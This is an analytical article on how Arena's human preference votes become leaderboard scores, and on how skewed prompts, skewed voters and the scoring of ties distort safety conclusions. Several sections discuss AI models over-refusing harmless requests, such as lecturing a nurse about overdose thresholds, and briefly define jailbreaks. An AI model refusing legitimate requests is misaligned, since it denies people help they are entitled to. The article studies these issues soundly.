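# Who writes the prompts and casts the votes in human preference evaluations of AI, and what that does to safety conclusions

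## How human preference evaluations produce a score

In a human preference evaluation, people read answers from AI models and say which they prefer. This offers an alternative to benchmarks with answer keys, which work for arithmetic and multiple choice but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. The largest open evaluation is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. Visitors write prompts, compare answers and vote. The site uses the votes to calculate one score for each model, which it shows on a leaderboard.

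Some of the answers people compare are refusals, so their votes reflect opinions about safety as well as quality. How much weight those opinions deserve depends on who wrote the prompts and who voted.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a visitor wants help with a letter to her landlord. She types the request into an empty box. The site picks two models, sends the request to both, and shows the answers side by side without naming the models. If neither answer is clearly better, she can keep chatting with both. Then she votes for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, that they preset no prompts because they wanted a varied set of real requests.

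The site reveals which models she was talking to only after she votes. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the rankings, which keeps a company's reputation from deciding the result. If she continues the conversation, the site draws two new models for the next response, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten, because a large crowd of volunteers will not share a grading standard. Arena does not try to give voters a common standard. LMArena told users in a welcome post, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" The post also stressed that nobody gets paid for voting. The platform filters out conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns look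 statistically anomalous.

Arena now has a second source of votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These battles have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding, which has changed the mix of requests behind the leaderboard. The site also discards the vote when a user skips, so every vote from this source is for either A or B.

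### From votes to points

To get from battles to a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Each model gets a score. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a vote between them. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

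People usually quote the result on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A win rate of P corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)) points. A model that wins 60% of its battles against another has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, so the model leads by about 70 points. A 75% win rate gives a lead of about 191 points, and a 90% win rate about 382.

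The formula cannot handle ties, so the original Arena method counts each one as half a win and half a loss, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. If A wins 50 battles out of 100, B wins 30 and 20 are tied, A is counted as having 60 wins and has the same 70-point lead as before. Ameli and colleagues think this method discards information. In older models of ties, a voter declares a tie when the gap between two answers falls below some threshold. When these models used a single threshold for all pairs, their tie figures for Arena's votes were off by more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair cut the error by two orders of magnitude.

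A vote of "both are bad" is harder to score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research copy of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Scoring "both are bad" as a tie instead treats the two models as equally good, when the voter meant that they were equally bad. For example, if both models refuse a request and the annoyed visitor votes "both are bad", scoring the vote as a tie only moves the models' scores closer together and doesn't count the refusal against either of them.

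Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others and corrects for this by giving more weight to battles between pairs that rarely come up. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of April 2026, concludes that the scores "remain unbiased" however Arena sets the sampling rates. That is true of the choice of models, but the weights don't correct for who votes or what prompts they write. As votes accumulate, the scores converge on those that Arena's particular mix of visitors and prompts would produce. The confidence intervals on the leaderboard also narrow, but they reflect only the noise in votes from that same mix.

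The same method can correct for some known biases. When Arena began counting battles from ordinary chats, it found that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term to the formula for each bias so that the fit could estimate it and remove it from the scores, but neither term adjusts for who is voting.

### The four choices behind any score

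Whoever designs a preference evaluation has to decide who writes the prompts, which models answer, who judges, and what to ask the judge. Arena's choices are one option among several, though they are so familiar that they can look like part of the method.

Anyone can write a prompt on Arena, and the mix of prompts affects the scores because the gap between models varies by task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on movie recommendations, which correspond to leads of nearly 590 points and 23 points. The samples are very small, but noise can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

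The company and the AI developers decide which models answer. The leaderboard consists of public models, each with at least 1,000 votes. Developers can also enter unreleased versions under code names, as many as the system can handle, and see the results privately. Critics have argued that a developer who tests many versions and releases the best one gets an inflated score. Arena has replied that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes come in. An 11-point advantage corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles instead of 50%.

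On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt normally judges the answers. Until the video section moved to the company's own website, however, members of a Discord chat community could vote on clips that other people had requested. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs", not which is more accurate or would be better for everyone concerned.

A check by Chiang and colleagues shows how much the last two choices can move a result. They took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models and gave the same prompts and answers to graduate students at Berkeley, who were told to check facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters between 72% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement with the voters to factual errors the voters had missed.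 They concluded that the votes were of decent quality, which is fair, but GPT-4-Turbo's win rate over Llama-2-13b was 81.2% among the original voters and 89.4% and 86.9% with the two students. Taken at face value, the increase from 81.2% to 89.4% adds more than 100 points to the rating gap between the two models, even though their answers had not changed.

### Refusals, and who gets to judge them

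On an open platform, the same person makes the request and judges the reply. This is an advantage when the request is for a letter to a landlord, because that person knows best what they needed, but it works differently when a model declines the request.

If a man asks two models for a message that will frighten his former partner into answering him, and only one writes it, he will probably vote for that model. His former partner has no vote, and the score doesn't count any harm the message might do to her. If a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous so that she can recognize an overdose, and a model lectures her instead of answering, she will rightly mark the refusal down. She knows that her reason for asking was innocent, which no outside rater could be sure of. The leaderboard records her vote and the man's in the same way.

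In an *ethical refusal*, a model declines a request on moral, legal or safety grounds. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks the ability or the information, as when someone asks a model without internet access for today's train times. Both can disappoint a voter, but only an ethical refusal reflects a judgment about harm. The *refusal penalty* is the fall in a model's win rate when it refuses.

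*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. The *compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. A safety test needs to measure both, because a model can get a compliance rate of zero by refusing every request, including harmless ones, or avoid over-refusal by helping with every request, including harmful ones.

For the same reason, a plain count of refusals says little about safety. If h is the share of harmful requests in the mix, c the compliance rate and r the rate of over-refusal, then

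overall refusal rate = h × (1 − c) + (1 − h) × r

The share of harmful requests, h, is probably small on Arena. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described, an automatic moderation tool flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. That figure is a rough guide at best, since such tools miss some unsafe requests and flag some safe ones. If h is 3%, two very different models can have almost the same overall refusal rate. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 10% of harmful requests and 7.5% of harmless ones. Both refuse about 7.6% of all requests, although model B helps with nine times as many harmful requests as model A. Most of the refusals by either model are of harmless requests, so voters who dislike refusals will mostly be reacting to those.

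### Arena's place in 2026

When Chiang and colleagues described Arena, it was a small academic project that had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month.

Arena is also a large business. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported the January funding round, which followed a $100 million round the previous May. Arena earns its money from a service called AI Evaluations, which started in September 2025. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service sells AI developers and other companies detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users, and that it reached $100 million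 in annualized revenue within eight months. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

Arena's votes affect more than its public leaderboard. Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, and its FAQ tells users that their feedback can influence "which models move forward". According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which ranks models using AI systems built on millions of past user preferences. A taste that Arena's voters share can therefore affect a ranking without any new votes.

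Angelopoulos compares this process to democracy, with voting as "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The comparison is generous, because Arena has no register of voters and invites visitors to vote as often as they like, whereas an election gives each registered voter one vote.

In the founding paper's discussion of limitations, Chiang and colleagues wrote that their study focused on helpfulness and "overlooks" the models' safety, which they thought needed a parallel evaluation mechanism. They also expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The company now claims a role in evaluating safety. When it announced its October 2026 funding, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and that it was taking on that role, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

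Arena released an Alignment Index with the announcement, which it builds from sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks for users. The index tracks actions the user did not authorize, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a job. It does not cover how often a model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

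## How the mix of prompts and voters changes a result

A model's win rate is an average over different kinds of prompts and voters. A model might do well when programmers ask for code and badly when teenagers ask for jokes, so its overall result depends on how many votes come from each group. Two evaluations with different mixes can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, even if both were run correctly.

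### Breaking a win rate into cells

Take only the decided votes, those for one answer or the other, and sort them into cells, with one cell for each combination of prompt type p and voter group g. Let s(p, g) be the cell's share of all decided votes and w(p, g) the model's win rate within the cell. The model's overall win rate is

W = Σ s(p, g) × w(p, g)

where the sum runs over all cells and the shares add up to 1. The target population, meaning the people and uses that the result should describe, has its own shares, t(p, g). If people in each cell of the sample vote like their counterparts in the target population, the sample misses the right answer by

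error = Σ (s(p, g) − t(p, g)) × w(p, g)

A skewed sample doesn't change a model's overall win rate if the model wins equally often in every combination of prompt type and voter group, because the errors in the combinations' shares of the votes cancel out. The error is large when the win rate varies a lot between combinations and the sample has too many votes from those where it is especially high or low. Refusals can cause this variation, since a model that refuses may lose nearly every vote on one type of prompt and do about as well as its competitors on the rest.

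In a hypothetical example, a cautious model wins 52% of decided votes against a rival on ordinary prompts. On sensitive prompts, which it refuses and the rival answers, it wins only 8%. The models' answers and the voters' preferences stay the same, and only the share of sensitive prompts changes. If 1% of prompts are sensitive, the cautious model wins 0.99 × 52% + 0.01 × 8% = 51.56% overall, a lead of about 11 points on the leaderboard scale. The models tie when about 4.5% of prompts are sensitive. At 10%, the cautious model wins 47.6% of votes and trails by about 17 points.

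The mix of voters can also change which model wins. In an example where sensitive prompts still make up 5% of the total, two groups of voters agree about ordinary prompts but not about refusals. On sensitive prompts, the first group favors the refusal 5% of the time and the second group 45%. If the second group makes up 10% of voters, the cautious model wins 9% of the votes on sensitive prompts and 49.85% overall, so it narrowly loses. If the second group makes up half the voters, those figures rise to 25% and 50.65%, and the cautious model narrowly wins.

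This large change in who votes raises the cautious model's win rate by less than one percentage point, because the two groups of voters disagree on only one prompt in twenty. On a test made up entirely of sensitive prompts, the same change would raise its win rate from 9% to 25%. The choice of voters can therefore matter far more in a safety test than on a general leaderboard.

### What a single score computes when voters differ

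A leaderboard score combines all the cells, with no record of why people voted as they did. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the voter's income or the instructions a rater received. They proved that when there is hidden context, fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to each option ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

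The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. On Arena's leaderboard, the options are models, and Arena's weights correct for some pairs being compared more often than others, so the result should apply fairly well.

The model with the highest average win rate, called the Borda winner, can still lose a head-to-head vote against another model. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70% and it ranks first. If the site removed C, A would take the lead, even though no voter had changed their mind about A or B.

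A second problem is that votes record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students badly. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain twenty units. Showing it would benefit students by 3.2 units on average, but 80% would vote against it.

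More votes would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit. They also found that the Bradley–Terry ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if, roughly, the unrecorded differences between people spread opinion in the same way for every option. That condition may be reasonable for two versions of a cover letter, but it is much less plausible when one answer is a refusal, which some people strongly resent and others hardly mind.

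Taking strength of feeling into account would not always be better either. The paper warns that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the man who wants a message to frighten his former partner may want it very badly.

The same paper includes an experiment on how the mix of judgments affects safety. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the standard method to train models that score answers, then had them score pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

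The scoring model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the one trained on both. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance, scoring the more helpful answer higher only 49.5% of the time. The experiment shows that pooling two standards can produce a score that follows neither of them. It doesn't measure how much ordinary groups of people differ, because these raters differed as a result of their instructions.

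### Four steps from visitor to vote

The shares in the formula are the product of four separate steps. For any group of people and type of prompt,

number of votes = visitors in the group × prompts per visitor × share of those prompts that are of this type × share of those battles that end in a vote

The first step is who arrives. A nurse who has never heard of Arena cannot contribute a vote, however typical her needs are.

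Even a representative group of visitors might not type representative prompts. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot at work might visit a comparison site in the evening and ask it riddles. Chiang and colleagues recognized that their data, which came mostly from a chat website, might not reflect how people use models in specialized fields or inside other products.

Results also depend on which visitors vote. Arena had recorded more than a million visitors by March 2024, but only about 90,000 users had voted by January of that year. Some of the others probably came for the site's ordinary chat mode, which Chiang and colleagues gave as a reason visits might not lead to votes. People may also decide whether to vote based on the answers they see. In the first invented example, suppose 5% of prompts are sensitive and people are twice as likely to vote when one of the models refuses. Sensitive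 prompts then account for about 9.5% of votes, and the cautious model trails by 15 points instead of 1.

The result also depends on who returns, because someone who votes every day counts many times. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters whose activity spanned at least a month were 6% of the total and cast 29% of the votes. The most active 1% of voters cast 22%. These figures are approximate because the data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. If refusals drive some people away, those who remain will be more tolerant of refusals than those who arrived. The opposite could happen if people who enjoy provoking refusals return most often.

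People who stay may also change their standards. Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of models whose versions had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% overall. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote, but the share also rose within the same voters, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the trend. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend.

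The ranking was much steadier. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. This is good evidence that voters can become more demanding without changing the models' ranking, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled figure could hide opposite changes in different pairs of models.

### Why prompts and voters are hard to separate

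On an open platform, people judge answers to their own prompts, so an apparent difference between prompts may be a difference between the people who wrote them. If the two invented groups of voters are equal in size, but the group more tolerant of refusals writes only a tenth of the sensitive prompts, the cautious model wins 9% of the votes on sensitive prompts and 49.85% overall. These figures are the same as when the tolerant group was a tenth of the voters and everyone asked the same things, so nobody could tell the two situations apart from the votes alone. If all the voters in the equal-sized groups had instead judged a random selection of the same prompts, the cautious model would have won 50.65% overall.

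*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both the thing under study and the outcome. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized subjects and also like detailed answers full of technical terms. An analyst who doesn't know which users are experts may conclude that everyone wants technical answers to medical questions, even though a worried patient with the same question might prefer a plainer answer.

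The same difficulty arises in real data when votes are split by language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages, using about 89,000 decided votes on 52 models. The top five models in the overall ranking moved 5 to 14 places on average when the votes came from a single language family. One of them, Grok-4, came last in the family that includes Arabic. It may have written poor Arabic, or the people who wrote in Arabic may have had different tastes or asked about different things. The data don't identify the voters, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

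Some of that movement must be noise. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, enough for each of 52 models to appear about twice, and they tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. They also point out that most decided votes on Arena cancel out, with one voter preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. This would happen even without the distinct groups with conflicting opinions that they infer from it. If every voter had the same 60% chance of preferring A, 40 of every 100 votes would go to B and cancel 40 of the votes for A. The evidence for real differences between languages comes from the separate rankings, and it is strongest for the languages with the most votes.

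Recording who the voters are would help, provided that each group has judged each type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when this condition isn't met, using a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels, so that every pair of answers had one verdict for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They trained scoring models on datasets that varied in how often the rater's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched, helpfulness raters saw only ordinary requests and harmlessness raters saw only provocative ones. All three model designs then predicted each kind of rater's verdicts on the other's prompts with just under 55% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the missing combinations of rater and prompt. Better designs also helped, but they could not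 make up for combinations that were missing altogether.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favor assigning prompts at random across a representative group of people. Who people are then no longer affects which prompts they judge, although they may still disagree about the answers. Random assignment has a drawback that matters for refusals. A stranger who receives the nurse's question about painkillers doesn't know why she asked and has no use for the answer, so his vote measures something different from hers.

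Confounding is also harmless for some purposes. Arena's votes directly measure which model its visitors prefer on the prompts they choose to write, and someone who only wants to know that doesn't need to separate the effect of the visitors from the effect of the prompts. Confounding becomes a problem when someone applies the result to a school or a hospital, where different people ask different things.

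### Confidence intervals and skewed samples

The confidence interval beside a score accounts for random variation in which votes were collected, but not for the error from a process that consistently collects the wrong mix of prompts and voters.

Suppose 1% of the target population's prompts are sensitive, but sensitive prompts account for 10% of the votes in the sample. In the first invented example, the cautious model's true win rate is then 51.56%, but the sample's will tend toward 47.6%. With 100 decided votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 57%, which includes the true rate. It narrows to 46.6% to 48.6% with 10,000 votes and to 47.5% to 47.7% with a million, so more votes make the estimate more precise but leave it about four percentage points too low.

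Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. It can rarely be observed directly, but vaccination surveys can be checked against official records. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of adults in India between May and September 2021. The larger one typically had 25,000 respondents and overestimated the share of people with a first dose by an average of 37%. The smaller one had about 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 against the official vaccination rate. In 29 of them, the confidence interval did not include the official rate, and 24 of those surveys overestimated it.

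Some of those surveys were wrong by a wide margin, even though they asked about a plain fact. A preference evaluation has no official record to check against, so a similar error could go unnoticed.

### How a few votes can change the leader

Near the top of a leaderboard, the gaps between scores can be so small that a handful of votes decides the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed the leading model, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

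The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4, and one of them lost both of the decisive votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry fit, which adjusts a model's score more when a result is more surprising. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equally rated model.

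This was a search for the worst case, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly reflects how close the top two models were. Huang and colleagues found much the same in professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Still, one keen visitor might cast more than two votes in an evening. Leaderboards that ranked models by their confidence intervals were also sensitive to small deletions.

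Rankings were much more stable on MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They think the expert raters and carefully designed prompts are the likely reason. That may be right, but MT-bench had only six models, and the paper also found that rankings are harder to overturn when the gaps between scores are wide. If the six models differed greatly in quality, almost any raters would have produced a stable ranking.

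### Ties as a sign of easy prompts

The invented examples left out ties, which make up a large share of real votes and also depend on the prompts. Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie more often means the question was easy. Any two competent models will name the capital of France correctly, and a voter who sees the same answer twice has little choice but to vote for a tie.

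In three sets of battles from Arena, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 of these battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings had almost no effect on how often voters chose a draw, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unevenly matched models. This fits the earlier finding by Ameli and colleagues that a single threshold for ties describes Arena's votes badly.

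Tang and colleagues also tried ignoring draws when they updated the ratings. This improved the ratings' predictions of later battles by 0.5% to 3% on average across four rating methods. If draws were good evidence that two models are equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse. The gains were small, though, and the link between draws and prompt difficulty was clear only at the very bottom of the scale. The evidence is enough to doubt that a draw means two models are equal, but most draws remain unexplained.

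The share of easy prompts can change the gaps on a leaderboard because easy prompts tend to produce more draws. Suppose one model wins 60% of decided votes against another. With no draws, it leads by 70 rating points. If each draw counts as half a win, the lead falls to 56 points when 20% of the votes are draws and to 42 points when 40% are. The same two models would therefore look more alike on a site whose visitors ask easier questions.

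Draws may also hide some refusals. In the votes Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Together, these make up about the same share as the draws in Tang and colleagues' study, which probably counted both kinds of vote as draws. If so, a battle in which both models refused to help could look the same in that study's data as one in which both answered an easy question correctly.

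## Who uses open voting platforms and what they ask

The previous section's examples used invented shares of prompts and voters. Arena's real shares are harder to determine because the company has published a lot about what its visitors ask but very little about who they are.

### What Arena has published about its voters

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, but did not base this on a survey. LMArena later told visitors that its community ranged from "AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers, and everyday users", but gave no figures for any group. Outside researchers have formed a similar impression, also without counts. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, describes the users as researchers, engineers and early adopters who may notice small differences between answers that other people would miss. Singh,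 Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, think the users lean toward developers.

The data that Arena releases doesn't show who its voters are. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced a set of about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Each record contains the conversation, the vote, a session identifier, the vote's place in the session, and tags for the type of prompt. The records have no field for age, gender, country, occupation or politics, and Arena's founding paper gives no figures for them either. LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* requires users to state that they are old enough to form a binding contract, which formally excludes children but doesn't show whether most voters are 20 or 50. The language of a prompt is the best public clue to where a voter lives, but a poor one, since a prompt in Russian could come from Moscow or Brooklyn.

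OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts by the user's self-reported age and by whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. Public data doesn't allow the same breakdown of Arena's votes, so anyone who wants to know how different groups judge AI models has to recruit participants and ask them about themselves.

Individual voters have also become harder to follow over time. The public log for 2023 and 2024 includes a scrambled network address for each vote, but Caoui notes that the 2025 release identifies users only within a session, so someone who returns in a later session looks like a new voter.

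A few people cast many votes in a single session. LMArena reported that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, while the longest session had 118 votes. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People who stay for many rounds may have different tastes, but the task also changes after the first round, because the site includes the previous winner's answer in the conversation it gives the models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell less when that answer came from another Gemini model, so the earlier answer probably explains some of the change.

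Chiang and colleagues compared their voters with one other group, the Berkeley graduate students, who checked facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Besides the battles with Llama-2-13b, the students judged battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo won 76.3% of these among the original voters, and 82.5% and 89.4% with the two students. The original voters again chose the stronger model less often than the students did, although the two students also differed from each other by about seven points. The comparison is useful evidence about how carefully people vote, but it can't show how the public would have voted, because Berkeley graduate students are not a representative sample of the public either.

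### What Arena's visitors ask

The mix of languages on Arena has changed quickly. In January 2024, English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell to 6.2% by January 2025. By mid-2025, slightly more than half of prompts were in English.

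Changes in who votes and what they ask are a problem for a leaderboard that retires old models, because a retired model keeps a score based on earlier voters and prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. When the tasks shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second, withdrawing D halfway through changed the order of the other models as well. The researchers chose the win rates to make the problem visible, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how much it has affected Arena.

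Chiang and colleagues used software to group similar prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo name each group from ten examples. They found 600 groups, including poetry, coding, math and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. They rightly took this as a sign that the prompts were diverse, but a diverse collection can still have the wrong proportions. If a third of all prompts were about code but spread over a hundred small programming topics, no single group would look large.

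As an example of skewed interests, Singh and colleagues note that in a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations, nobody mentioned Chaucer, while dozens of people asked about *Star Trek*. This would be stronger evidence of a skew if we also knew how often people ask ChatGPT about Chaucer.

Many prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, had access to the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models. In 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing exact and near duplicates cut the total by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena's releases leave out duplicates, so the prompts in them look more varied than those users submitted. Repeated prompts may also be easier. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, voters chose "both are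 bad" on 11.1% of the prompts flagged as recurring often, compared with 17.1% overall.

Changes in prompt type are harder to measure than changes in language because someone has to define the types. In the 2025 release, LMArena classed 37% of prompts as hard, 26% as coding, 21% as tests of following instructions, 12% as creative writing and 7% as math. A prompt can belong to several categories. The shares of hard and coding prompts were higher than in earlier data, and the other three were lower.

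LMArena explained that most of the fall in instruction-following prompts came from a change in the AI model that applied the labels. *Precision* is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. Recall divided by precision is how often the classifier applies a label relative to how often it should. In LMArena's tests, the old classifier had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566, so it applied the instruction-following label 1.57 times as often as it should have. The new one had a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886, which lowers that figure to 0.79. The change of classifier would therefore have halved the measured share even if the prompts had stayed the same.

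The same calculation suggests that the new classifier labels about 20% more prompts as hard than the old one, which could explain some of that category's growth. The two classifiers label prompts as creative writing equally often, so the decline in that category probably reflects a real change in what people asked.

### How Arena's prompts compare with ordinary use

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the best record of ordinary use. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, it randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from conversations that logged-in adults on consumer plans had between May 2024 and July 2025. Requests for practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

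Caoui used an AI model to sort Arena's English battles into the same categories, which allows a direct comparison. In the table below, Caoui reports the Arena figures and the ChatGPT figure for math and coding. The other ChatGPT figures come from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

| Topic | Arena, June–August 2024 | Arena, April–July 2025 | ChatGPT, by 2025 |
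|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33.1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% | 29% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% | 24% |
| Math and coding | 25.3% | 17.2% | 5.1% |

Arena's visitors ask for much the same things as other people, but in different proportions. In 2025, the share of math and coding was more than three times as large on Arena as on ChatGPT, and the share of practical guidance was about two-thirds as large. The share of math and coding fell on both sites over the year, but faster on ChatGPT, where it had been 12% in 2024.

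A difference of this size can change which of two closely matched models ranks first. Suppose a model wins 60% of decided votes against its rival on math and coding prompts and 48% on all others. With Arena's 2025 mix of prompts, it wins 50.1% overall and ranks just ahead. With ChatGPT's mix, it wins 48.6% and trails by about 10 rating points.

Comparing LMArena with ChatGPT depends heavily on using the same categories for both sites. LMArena counted 26% of the prompts in its 2025 release as coding, while Caoui put only 13% of the English battles from the same release in that category. LMArena tagged any conversation that involved code, whereas Caoui gave each battle a single main topic. Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so coding appears about six times as common on LMArena by LMArena's count and about three times as common by Caoui's.

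ChatGPT's consumer accounts also cover only part of ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its Signals data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding tool, and therefore probably understate business and technical use. A company choosing a model for its programmers may find Arena's mix of prompts closer to its needs than ChatGPT's. A charity that wants a chatbot to advise people about their housing rights would probably find ChatGPT's mix closer.

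### How common sensitive requests are

The share of sensitive requests matters most for conclusions about safety, but it can't be determined from the ChatGPT study, which classifies requests by the kind of help people want, not by whether that help could hurt someone. A request for a threatening letter would count as writing, and a question about a dangerous dose of painkillers would count as a request for information.

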